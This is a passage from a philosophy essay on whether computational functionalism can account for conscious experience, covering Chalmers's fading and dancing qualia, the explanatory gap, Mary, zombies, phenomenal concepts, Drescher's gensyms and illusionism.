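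4. If it vanished all at once, replacing one neuron would end a rich experience, which is very implausible.
5. If it faded, someone partway along would be conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything they experienced, which is also very implausible.
6. So Robot probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers calls the person in the fifth step Joe and places him at a basketball game. Joe says the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he experiences only a dull pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears a distant rumble. Every process in his head works as it did when he had only neurons, so he is not lying or confused. Chalmers thinks we have good reason to believe that a conscious, rational person can generally make accurate judgements about their own experience.

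Chalmers allows that experience could fade by degrees, but he objects to what Joe would be like halfway. He says this makes his argument different from the old puzzle in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one by one and asks when it stops being a heap.

### Whether Joe could be wrong

Searle suggested that a patient whose neurons are being replaced by chips might know what was happening and be unable to say so. The patient would want to shout that they were going blind, but would hear their own voice say "I see a red object in front of me". Chalmers replies that the remaining neurons do just what they did before, and nobody thinks the chips are responsible for the patient's horror, so this new belief would have to be unconnected to anything the system does.

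However, people can be badly wrong about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients have damaged reasoning, while the processes of Joe, the subject of his fading qualia thought experiment, work as well as anyone's. Block objects that this begs the question, as Mogensen (2025) explains in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. If Joe reports bright red when he experiences dull pink, we could well say that his introspection is malfunctioning. Chalmers can deny this only by assuming that anything with the same functional organisation as a healthy person is healthy too.

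This objection is strong because all our evidence that people judge their experiences accurately comes from people with ordinary brains. We cannot assume that it applies to someone with silicon in place of half their neurons. Chalmers can still say that it would be strange for introspection to fail so completely without any change in how it works.

Mogensen tries to avoid the choice between fading and sudden disappearance. Suppose a vivid experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and the pattern has to be *brain* activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that what is left is a brain. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle bit by bit with gold. At some point it is no longer clear whether the statue is a bronze, but it is never a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, it becomes less and less clear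 whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he never definitely has a dull one. So nobody who is definitely conscious is wrong about what they experience.

This reply could fail if surgeons replaced all the neurons for vision first. Joe might then have normal hearing but no visual experience, and he would not notice. Mogensen therefore has to assume holism about experience, the view that each part of a person's experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. On this view, replacing the neurons for vision would make it unclear whether Joe experienced anything, rather than remove only his visual experience. Chalmers himself accepts a form of holism. Some people reject it because they think activity in one visual area can be an experience on its own. But a person might be unable to introspect such an experience, so those who reject holism already have a reason to doubt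 that people always know what they experience.

Mogensen's reply also requires that borderline cases of consciousness be possible, which Chalmers and many others find hard to accept. Mogensen answers that evolution from single cells to humans was gradual, so a sharp boundary would be surprising.

### Whether experience could vanish suddenly

Chalmers rejects sudden disappearance because, in every fundamental law we know of, small causes have small effects. Sebastián and Martínez proposed in 2024 that experience might be an exception. As Mogensen reports, they imagine that the vividness of an experience, *H*, changes over time at a rate given by:

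*dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵*

*L* corresponds to the number of active neurons. When *L* is 0, a vivid experience settles at *H* = 1. When *L* falls to −0.25, *H* settles at about 0.71. If *L* falls any lower, *H* can settle only at 0, so a tiny further drop in *L* ends the experience.

Mogensen points out that they give no reason to think experience follows such an equation. Even if it does, *H* still passes through every value in between as it falls from 0.71 to 0, so the experience would fade, though perhaps very quickly.

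He has a different defence of sudden disappearance, based on the distinction between vehicle and content. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until the sentence can no longer be read. If experience works this way, replacing neurons would weaken the vehicle but leave the content unchanged, and Joe would not be wrong about any colours before the experience ended. This should appeal to a representationalist, though it means that replacing a single neuron could end a vivid experience.

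### Whether chips could replace neurons

Another objection is that nobody could replace the neurons with silicon. Cao points out that neurons do many chemical jobs at once, which makes a silicon neuron look very hard to build. Chalmers replies that if silicon cannot do what a neuron does, no silicon system has a brain's functional organisation, so his principle does not apply to silicon. He claims only that a system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious one has the same experiences.

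If only living neurons could have that organisation, the principle would not apply to nations or clerks. It does not cover machines that behave like people but work differently inside, such as an enormous lookup table, because surgeons could not turn a brain into such a machine without changing the brain's organisation.

### Switching between two circuits

The fading argument does not rule out an inverted spectrum. If a silicon copy sees blue where the original sees red, the people partway between them might see purple, and they need not be wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences are. Chalmers addresses this case with a second argument.

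Suppose again that a person and their silicon copy experience the same apple differently, one as red and the other as blue. If the brain is replaced in ten equal stages, at least one stage must make a difference that a person could notice, because red and blue are so different. The two systems on either side of that stage differ only in that one has neurons where the other has a silicon circuit.

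In Chalmers's next thought experiment, surgeons install a copy of the silicon circuit in the first system as a backup, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the circuit in control. When they flip the switch, the person's experience of the apple changes from red to blue, or to another noticeably different colour, and when they flip it back, the experience changes back. But the two circuits affect the rest of the brain in exactly the same way, so the person does not say "Something strange is going on!" or even pause. They notice no change, even though they are paying full attention. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than Joe's mistake.

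He adds that if experience depended on physical details that make no difference to function, our experience of colour might be changing in this way now, because the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons go on doing the same jobs. A biological theorist can reply that replacing one molecule with another of the same kind is very different from replacing a neuron with a chip, but then has to say which physical differences matter and why.

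Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find it absurd that the person would notice no change in experience. If the circuit is at the back of the brain and sends the same signals to the front as the neurons did, the processes that judge experience receive the same input as before. Mogensen reports that Chalmers, who once thought the dancing argument stronger, now prefers the fading one.

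Chalmers imagines doing the experiment on himself. He predicts he would report a constant red, and thinks this report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But he would report the same thing even if his experience had alternated between colors, so the report could not show whether it had stayed constant.

He also admits some gaps in the argument. It allows for a swap between two shades of red so similar that the change at each stage would be too small to notice. It does not apply directly to copies that run much faster or slower than a brain. Flipping a switch does not change anyone's history, so the argument also cannot rule out that experience depends on the past, and it does not settle whether Swampman has experiences.

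If both arguments succeed, they show that the same functional organisation always comes with the same experience in a world with our laws, but not that experience *is* functional organisation. Chalmers draws only the first conclusion. He calls this view nonreductive functionalism and says that it is compatible with some forms of dualism. The arguments start from the fact that people with brains have experiences and do not explain why. Every step would hold if a bridge law simply linked each kind of organisation with an experience. An identity theorist can therefore use these arguments against someone who thinks that only neurons can support experience, but not against a dualist who accepts such a law.

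## The hard problem and the replies to it

Chalmers thinks a silicon copy of a person's brain would have that person's experiences, but he denies that the experiences *are* the copy's functional organisation. His reason is the hard problem, which is to explain why any such organisation comes with experience at all. Philosophers have developed this problem into several objections to identity theories. In each, someone could know every bit in a visual system, and everything the system does with those bits, without knowing what red is like.

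### The explanatory gap

Levine (1983) introduced the term "explanatory gap" in *Materialism and Qualia*, where he compared "pain is the firing of C-fibres" with "heat is the motion of molecules". We know heat by what it does, such as melting ice and boiling water. Physicists can show how moving molecules do these things, which leaves nothing about heat unexplained. We know pain partly by what it does, and neuroscientists might show how C-fibres do that. But we also know pain by how it feels, and nothing about C-fibres seems to explain why their firing feels like that, rather than like a tickle or like nothing.

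The same argument applies to data:

1. An identity fully explains an experience only if it shows why something with those computational properties would have the features by which we know the experience.
2. We know an experience of red partly by what it is like.
3. Facts about data and their use explain what the experience does, but not what it is like.
4. So "the experience of red is these data" does not fully explain the experience.

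This does not show that the identity is false, since experience could be computation even if we never understood how. Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* describes the argument as deliberately weaker than an argument for dualism. But in his later work Levine has moved towards strong emergentism, the view that experience is a new feature of the world that nothing more basic explains.

### Kripke on what could have been otherwise

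Levine reworked an argument by Saul Kripke, who did want to show that such identities are false. Kripke held that a true identity is true in every possible world. If water is H2O, water could not have been anything else.

It may seem that there could have been. Kripke's explanation is that when we try to imagine water without H2O, we really imagine some other clear liquid in the lakes and rivers. Similarly, when we try to imagine molecular motion without heat, we imagine moving molecules that do not make anyone feel warm. Water and heat are different from the appearances by which we recognise them, so we can confuse the two. Kripke thought this explanation was not available for experience:

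1. If an experience of red is certain data in use, neither could possibly occur without the other.
2. It seems that each could occur without the other.
3. When a true identity seems as though it could have been false, we have confused one of the things with something that only appears to be it.
4. Nothing only appears to be an experience of red, because anything that feels like one is one.
5. So we cannot explain the appearance away here, and we have reason to think that the identity is false.

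Lewis could reject the first step. For him "pain" works like "the winning number", so a different state could have been pain. Kripke answered that the number that won the lottery might have lost, but a particular pain could not have existed without being a pain. Identity theorists who agree with Kripke have to reject the third step by finding another reason why the identity seems as though it could have been false.

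### Mary and the tomato

The knowledge argument comes from Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows every physical, chemical and neuroscientific fact about colour vision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Jackson included "functional roles" in what she knows, so she also knows which data a ripe tomato produces in people's brains and how their brains use those data. Then she leaves the room and sees a tomato.

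1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical and functional facts about seeing red.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. So there is a fact about seeing red that is neither physical nor functional.

In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) restated the argument and stressed that Mary also learns something about other people. She had studied their brains for years without knowing what they experienced when they looked at tomatoes.

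Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities, not information. She can now imagine red, remember it and recognise it, much as someone who learns to ski gains a skill they could not have got from a book. But people can see finer differences between shades than they can remember. Someone looking at a particular shade of red knows what it is like at that moment, even if they could not pick it out from similar shades a minute later, so they seem to have the knowledge without the abilities.

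Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He said that if someone tried to fool her with a blue banana, she would notice at once, because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her. He also described RoboMary, a robot whose software lets her see only in black and white. She studies colour-sighted robots of the same model, works out what state a red object would put her in, and puts herself into that state, so she knows what red is like before seeing anything red. A critic can answer that RoboMary found out by getting into the state, which is a way of having the experience, while Mary was supposed to know what it was like without having it.

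Jackson originally concluded that qualia are real but cause nothing in the physical world. He later gave this up because, if qualia had no effects, they could not be what makes us believe in them or talk about them. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson says the knowledge argument fails. He compares redness with motion. If moving is just being at different places at different times, anyone who knows where a ball is at every moment can deduce that it moves. Jackson now thinks that someone who knew enough about the physical world, such as Mary, could likewise deduce the redness of our reds, although it does not seem that way. He does not carry out the deduction.

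### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. It looks at a tomato, stores the same data, uses them in the same way and says "what a lovely red", but it is not like anything to be the zombie. Chalmers uses zombies to argue against physicalism, and we can adapt the argument to data:

1. We can conceive of zombies without contradiction.
2. If we can conceive of something in this way, it is possible.
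3. If zombies are possible, the same data can have the same use without any experience.
4. So experiences are not data in use.

The zombie argument requires only that zombies be possible, not that they exist. Chalmers thinks they would break our laws of nature, as his fading qualia argument implies. But an identity has to hold in every possible world, so one possible zombie would refute the identity.

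*Function and Phenomenology* quotes the philosopher David Cole's complaint that simply supposing there could be such a system means supposing that functionalism is false. Chalmers can answer that he is doing more than supposing. He claims that no amount of knowledge or reasoning would show zombies to be incoherent, whereas enough knowledge of physics would show that a lake of H2O without water is incoherent.

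In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik disagrees. He argues that neuroscience implies that a brain like ours will shift its attention and distinguish among stimuli, much as physics implies that liquid H2O will trickle through your fingers. He thinks zombies become inconceivable once we understand this. But a zombie would do everything Tomasik lists, and Chalmers agrees that neuroscience can explain those things. Tomasik's argument therefore works only if such explanations cover everything about experience, which Chalmers denies.

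Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. They need to explain why conceivability misleads us about experience when it is usually our best guide to what is possible.

### An identity that people discover

David Papineau belongs to this second group. In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), he argues that we accept an identity between experiences and physical states because of evidence, and should not expect to deduce it. His main evidence is a causal argument much like Kim's argument about roles. Pain makes people wince, but every wince also has a physical cause that is enough to produce it. Unless winces always have two separate causes, pain must be physical.

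Unlike the argument from simplicity, this argument gives the identity theorist a reason to reject dualism that does not depend on counting laws. It is compatible with experiences being data, since data are physically stored states, but it does not favour data over other physical states. A dualist can deny that experiences have physical effects, as Jackson once did, but must then explain how people can know about experiences that have no effect on what they think.

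Like Block and Stalnaker, Papineau thinks it makes no sense to ask why an identity is true, so he has to explain why so many people keep asking. When we think about seeing red, he says, we often imagine something red, so the thought itself includes a faint version of the experience. We notice that a thought about neurons or data leaves out the feeling, and conclude that the neurons or data leave it out too. This does not follow, because a thought does not have to contain what it is about. For example, we can think about a toothache in scientific terms without feeling pain.

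This plausibly explains one source of the intuition, but there may be others, since people can be puzzled about why a brain state should hurt without imagining pain as they ask. Levine also argues that once we know enough about water and H2O, we can no longer sensibly ask how one could be the other, whereas the same question about pain and C-fibres still seems to make sense after we have accepted that they are identical. He calls identities like the one between pain and C-fibres "gappy". Papineau's reply works only if this gap comes entirely from the way we think about experience.

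### Two concepts of one thing

Brian Loar argued in 1990 that the gap arises because a person can think about one brain state through two quite different concepts. One is a scientific concept. The other is a phenomenal concept, which people apply to an experience by having, remembering or imagining it.

A gardener might recognise a certain weed whenever it comes up and think of it only as "that kind again". A botanist might know its Latin name and its genes but never have seen one. Neither could tell by thought alone that they had the same plant in mind. The gardener recognises the weed by its look, which is different from the weed itself, but Loar thought that a phenomenal concept picks out an experience directly. He could therefore reply to Kripke that the identity seems as though it could have been false because the two concepts have no logical connection, not because we have confused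 the experience with something that resembles it.

It also gives him an answer about Mary. In the room she has only the scientific concept. When she sees the tomato, she gains the phenomenal concept, and with it a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

Many physicalists have made proposals like this. In *Cognitive Architecture, Concepts, and Introspection*, Aydede and Güzeldere support the general approach but think most versions are ad hoc, because the defenders of those versions describe phenomenal concepts as simple, unanalysable and direct, which are just the features that would save physicalism, and give no independent reason to think people have such concepts. Levine made the same challenge in 2001, arguing that if phenomenal concepts are special, physicalists should explain in physical terms what makes them so.

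Aydede and Güzeldere look for the explanation in the way information flows from the senses to thought. People can tell that a dog is nearby by seeing it, hearing it bark or finding a chewed shoe, so their use of the concept "dog" carries little information about which sensory state they are in. The concept "red" depends much more closely on one kind of sensory state. When someone applies it to a tomato in front of them, it carries information about both the tomato's surface and the state of their visual system. Aydede and Güzeldere think that people use the same cognitive structure as a sensory concept, which refers to the tomato's colour, and as a phenomenal concept, which refers to the experience.

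On this account, nobody could form the phenomenal concept in the normal way without having been in the sensory state, so we should expect Mary to lack it. The concept also refers to a neural state without describing it in terms of neurons. The account fits the strong thesis well, because what the concept refers to depends on how the system uses it.

### Symbols that a program cannot read

The computer scientist Gary Drescher gives a simpler model in *Good and Real* (2006). Lisp programs can create a new symbol, called a gensym (short for "generated symbol"), which is guaranteed to differ from all the others. For Drescher's purpose, a program can tell whether two gensyms are the same one but can find out nothing else about them, because they have no parts or properties that it can inspect. Drescher suggests that sensations of colour are like gensyms for us.

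Suppose the growers give the fruit-sorting machine a speech unit. Whenever a fruit passes, the colour sensor sends this unit one of two gensyms, which we can call A for red fruit and B for green. The speech unit can compare gensyms, store them and link them to other information.

| Question to the machine | What it can report |
|---|---|
| Do these two fruits look the same colour? | Yes if both produced A or both produced B, otherwise no |
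| Have you seen this colour before? | Yes, if it stored the same gensym earlier |
| What goes with this colour? | Ripeness and the left gate, because it has linked them to A |
| How do you know the fruit is this colour? | It just looks that way, since the unit has no information about the sensor |
| What is A like, apart from what goes with it? | Nothing, except that it differs from B |
| Is your A the same as another machine's A? | It cannot tell |

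The machine would describe its colours much as people do. They would seem simple and obvious to it but impossible to put into words, even though engineers could explain every step that produced them. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett suggested that the difference between imagining a purple cow and imagining a green one might be just a 0 or 1 in one of the brain's "registers".

If another machine used B for red and A for green, it would give the same answers. "A" and "B" are our labels, and there may be nothing apart from what each symbol does that makes one machine's red the same as or different from the other's. Someone who thinks of colour experiences this way can say that Locke's story about swapped colours describes no real difference.

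Drescher also uses the comparison to answer the argument about Mary. He says that even if she knew everything about the brain structures that deal with red, she might have no idea whether the card in front of her was red. She would be like a programmer who has read all the code but whose own speech unit has just received a gensym for the first time. Dennett thinks that she could work out the card's colour from its effects on her. If Drescher is right, her surprise is compatible with a completely mechanical mind.

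Gensyms are too simple to model colour fully, because any two are either the same or different, whereas orange looks more like red than like blue. A better machine would need to report degrees of similarity without being able to report their basis, as McDermott's robot does.

A more serious problem is that nobody thinks the sorter becomes conscious when it gets a speech unit and two gensyms. The comparison explains why a system would *say* that its colours have a quality it cannot describe, but not why there should be anything it is like to have one. Astral Codex Ten's *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* accepts that a zombie with an unreadable code for red would describe it just as we describe our experience. Its author still feels that the zombie is not "experiencing" the redness, but cannot say what is missing. An identity theorist will take that to mean that nothing is missing. An opponent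 will say that the missing part is familiar to everyone and is hard to put into words for the reason Drescher gives.

### The master argument

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can do what physicalists want. Let C be whatever is supposed to be special about our concepts of experience, such as their directness or their lack of readable parts. He asks whether we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person that lacks C:

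1. If we can, the physical facts do not fully explain C, and there is a new gap where the old one was.
2. If we cannot, zombies have C too. But zombies do not know what red is like, because for them it is not like anything, so C does not explain how we know it.
3. So either physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain our knowledge of experience.

Gensyms fall under the second step. A programmer can explain everything about them, so a zombie version of the sorter would have them too.

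Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet reply that the second step describes our knowledge in a way that physicalists need not accept. A zombie would also recognise some of its inner states directly, and it too would be unable to deduce from physical facts any claim about those states framed in the concepts it used to recognise them. If we describe our knowledge in these neutral terms, the zombie has it too, and C can explain it. The zombie's states would not be experiences, but physicalists do not have to explain that difference, because they deny that zombies are possible.

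Chalmers thinks the neutral description leaves out the most important part, that people know what their experiences are like. Anyone who finds that knowledge obvious in their own case will find this reply hard to answer. But the reply relies on the same conviction that made zombies seem possible, so the master argument is unlikely to persuade a physicalist who already distrusts that conviction. It does show that physicalists have to say a purely physical system could have such knowledge, even when the knowledge is fully described, and cannot treat it as one more neutral fact for C to explain.

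### Illusionism

Keith Frankish thinks that physicalists should stop looking for phenomenal consciousness and explain why people believe in it. Chrisley and Sloman quote his distinction between weak and strong illusionism. On weak illusionism, phenomenal properties are real but introspection misrepresents them, for example as private or impossible to describe. On strong illusionism, which Frankish defends, there are no phenomenal properties. Chrisley and Sloman suggest "hallucinationism" as a better name for the strong view. In an illusion, a real straight stick may look bent, but when someone hallucinates a stick, there is no stick that they are seeing.

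The claim that experience is data fits weak illusionism. The data would be the experience, and a person's self-model would wrongly represent the data as something simple. Strong illusionists cannot accept the claim as it stands, because they think phenomenal consciousness does not exist. Dennett's position is harder to place. He said that what people call their qualia are complexes of dispositions to react, which they mistake for something private and ineffable.

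Critics say that illusionists deny the thing they were supposed to explain. They argue that a stick can look bent without being bent, but someone who seems to themselves to be in agony is in agony. They add that only a conscious subject can have an illusion. Chrisley and Sloman think this is a problem mainly for strong illusionism, since a weak illusionist can accept that there is something it is like to be the person who has the illusion.

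Strong illusionists answer that "seems" does not have to refer to an experience. If the sorter's speech unit represented A as a simple quality when A was a complicated pattern of voltages, the machine would be wrong about itself without experiencing anything. Frankish can say that people misrepresent themselves in a similar but much richer way. He accepts that people can be in agony, but denies that agony involves a special inner quality beyond the state's effects on what they want, attend to and remember.

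The reply is consistent, but it asks people to give up something most of them are more certain of than any theory. Some functionalists also think it goes too far. In *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns*, Clark argues that sensory qualities are real, as contents of consciousness that do not depend on concepts. He warns against declaring experience unreal before anyone has explained it, and thinks one of Frankish's own theories might help explain these qualities.

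Weak illusionists face a different complaint, that they have changed the subject. If "qualia" means properties that are private and ineffable, then data that merely seem to have those properties are not qualia. Chrisley and Sloman reply that people were wrong about gold for centuries but were still talking about gold. If "qualia" refers to whatever states cause people to talk about qualia, a theory can correct people's beliefs about those states without changing the subject.

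### Why people say there is a hard problem

In 2018 Chalmers gave the name "meta-problem" to the problem of explaining why people think and say that consciousness is hard to explain. Speech is behaviour, so scientists should be able to find a mechanism that produces it. Even most dualists can agree, since they accept that brain processes move the mouth.

Chrisley and Sloman quote Carruthers's list of what a theory of consciousness ought to explain, including why experiences seem to have a nature of their own, apart from their relations to other things, and why they seem indescribable, private and impossible to be wrong about. A strong illusionist would add why people say there is something it is like to have an experience. Gensyms and self-models are first attempts at such explanations. A global workspace does less well on its own, because broadcasting data to many processes does not explain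 why anyone would find the data mysterious.

There are several ways to study the meta-problem:

- Psychologists can ask children, and adults in different cultures, whether a perfect copy of a person might feel nothing, to find out how widespread the puzzlement is.
- Neuroscientists can look for the processes that produce people's judgements about their experiences, as distinct from those that let them see or feel.
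- Programmers can give a system limited information about its own processing and see whether it concludes that it has indescribable qualities. For this to mean much, the system would have to reach the conclusion without having learned from human writing about consciousness.

An explanation would also have to account for philosophers who deny that there is a hard problem. They may never have had the intuition, or may have it but think it is mistaken, just as people can still see an optical illusion when they know it is one.

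Illusionists hope that explaining why we believe in phenomenal consciousness would undermine that belief. If scientists could fully explain the belief without mentioning phenomenal consciousness, our having it would give us no reason to think phenomenal consciousness was real. This is especially awkward for someone who thinks experience has no effects. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Yudkowsky objects that such a person needs both a mysterious redness outside physics and an unrelated physical reason why Chalmers talks about "the mysterious redness of red".

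An identity theorist can accept the same explanation and draw the opposite conclusion, that experience is real. If experiences are the data that cause people to talk about experience, an explanation that mentions those data also mentions experience, under another description. The solution to the meta-problem would then support realism, but only for someone who already accepted the identity, since the explanation would be the same whether or not the identity were true.

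### Whether other theories do better

Chalmers directs his question at every physical theory, not just computational ones. *Function and Phenomenology* quotes him: "For any physical process we specify there will be an unanswered question". Mary could know everything about metabolism or the brain's electromagnetic field and still not know what red is like. A zombie would have living cells but no experience, and Kripke's own example was the firing of C-fibres. Anyone who rejects computational functionalism because bits do not explain the redness of red should therefore not assume that cells or fields explain it.

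A biological theory might still explain more *about* experience. If emotions come from the way brains regulate bodies, as Seth thinks, that could explain why hunger is unpleasant and why fear makes the heart race. But a functionalist can use the same explanation, as long as the regulation matters because of what it does. Integrated information theorists start from experience, but they also identify it with a physical structure, and we can just as reasonably ask why that structure should feel like anything.

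Dualists do not close the explanatory gap either. They accept bridge laws, such as Chalmers's double-aspect principle, as basic and say that explanation has to stop somewhere. Papineau also thinks explanation stops, but at an identity between conscious states and physical states.

Russellian monists, named after Bertrand Russell, offer a reply that may do better, but computational functionalists cannot easily borrow from it. Russellian monists point out that physicists describe what things like mass and charge do, but not what they are in themselves. They suggest that experience, or something simpler from which it is made, is the inner nature of matter. On this view, Mary cannot deduce what red is like because she learns only what matter does. A computation, however, can stay the same when the material changes, as it does between the electrical sorter and the water-driven one. If what an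 experience is like depended on the inner nature of the material, the same computation could come with different experiences or none. Russellian monists also have to explain how the inner natures of countless particles add up to one person's experience of a tomato.
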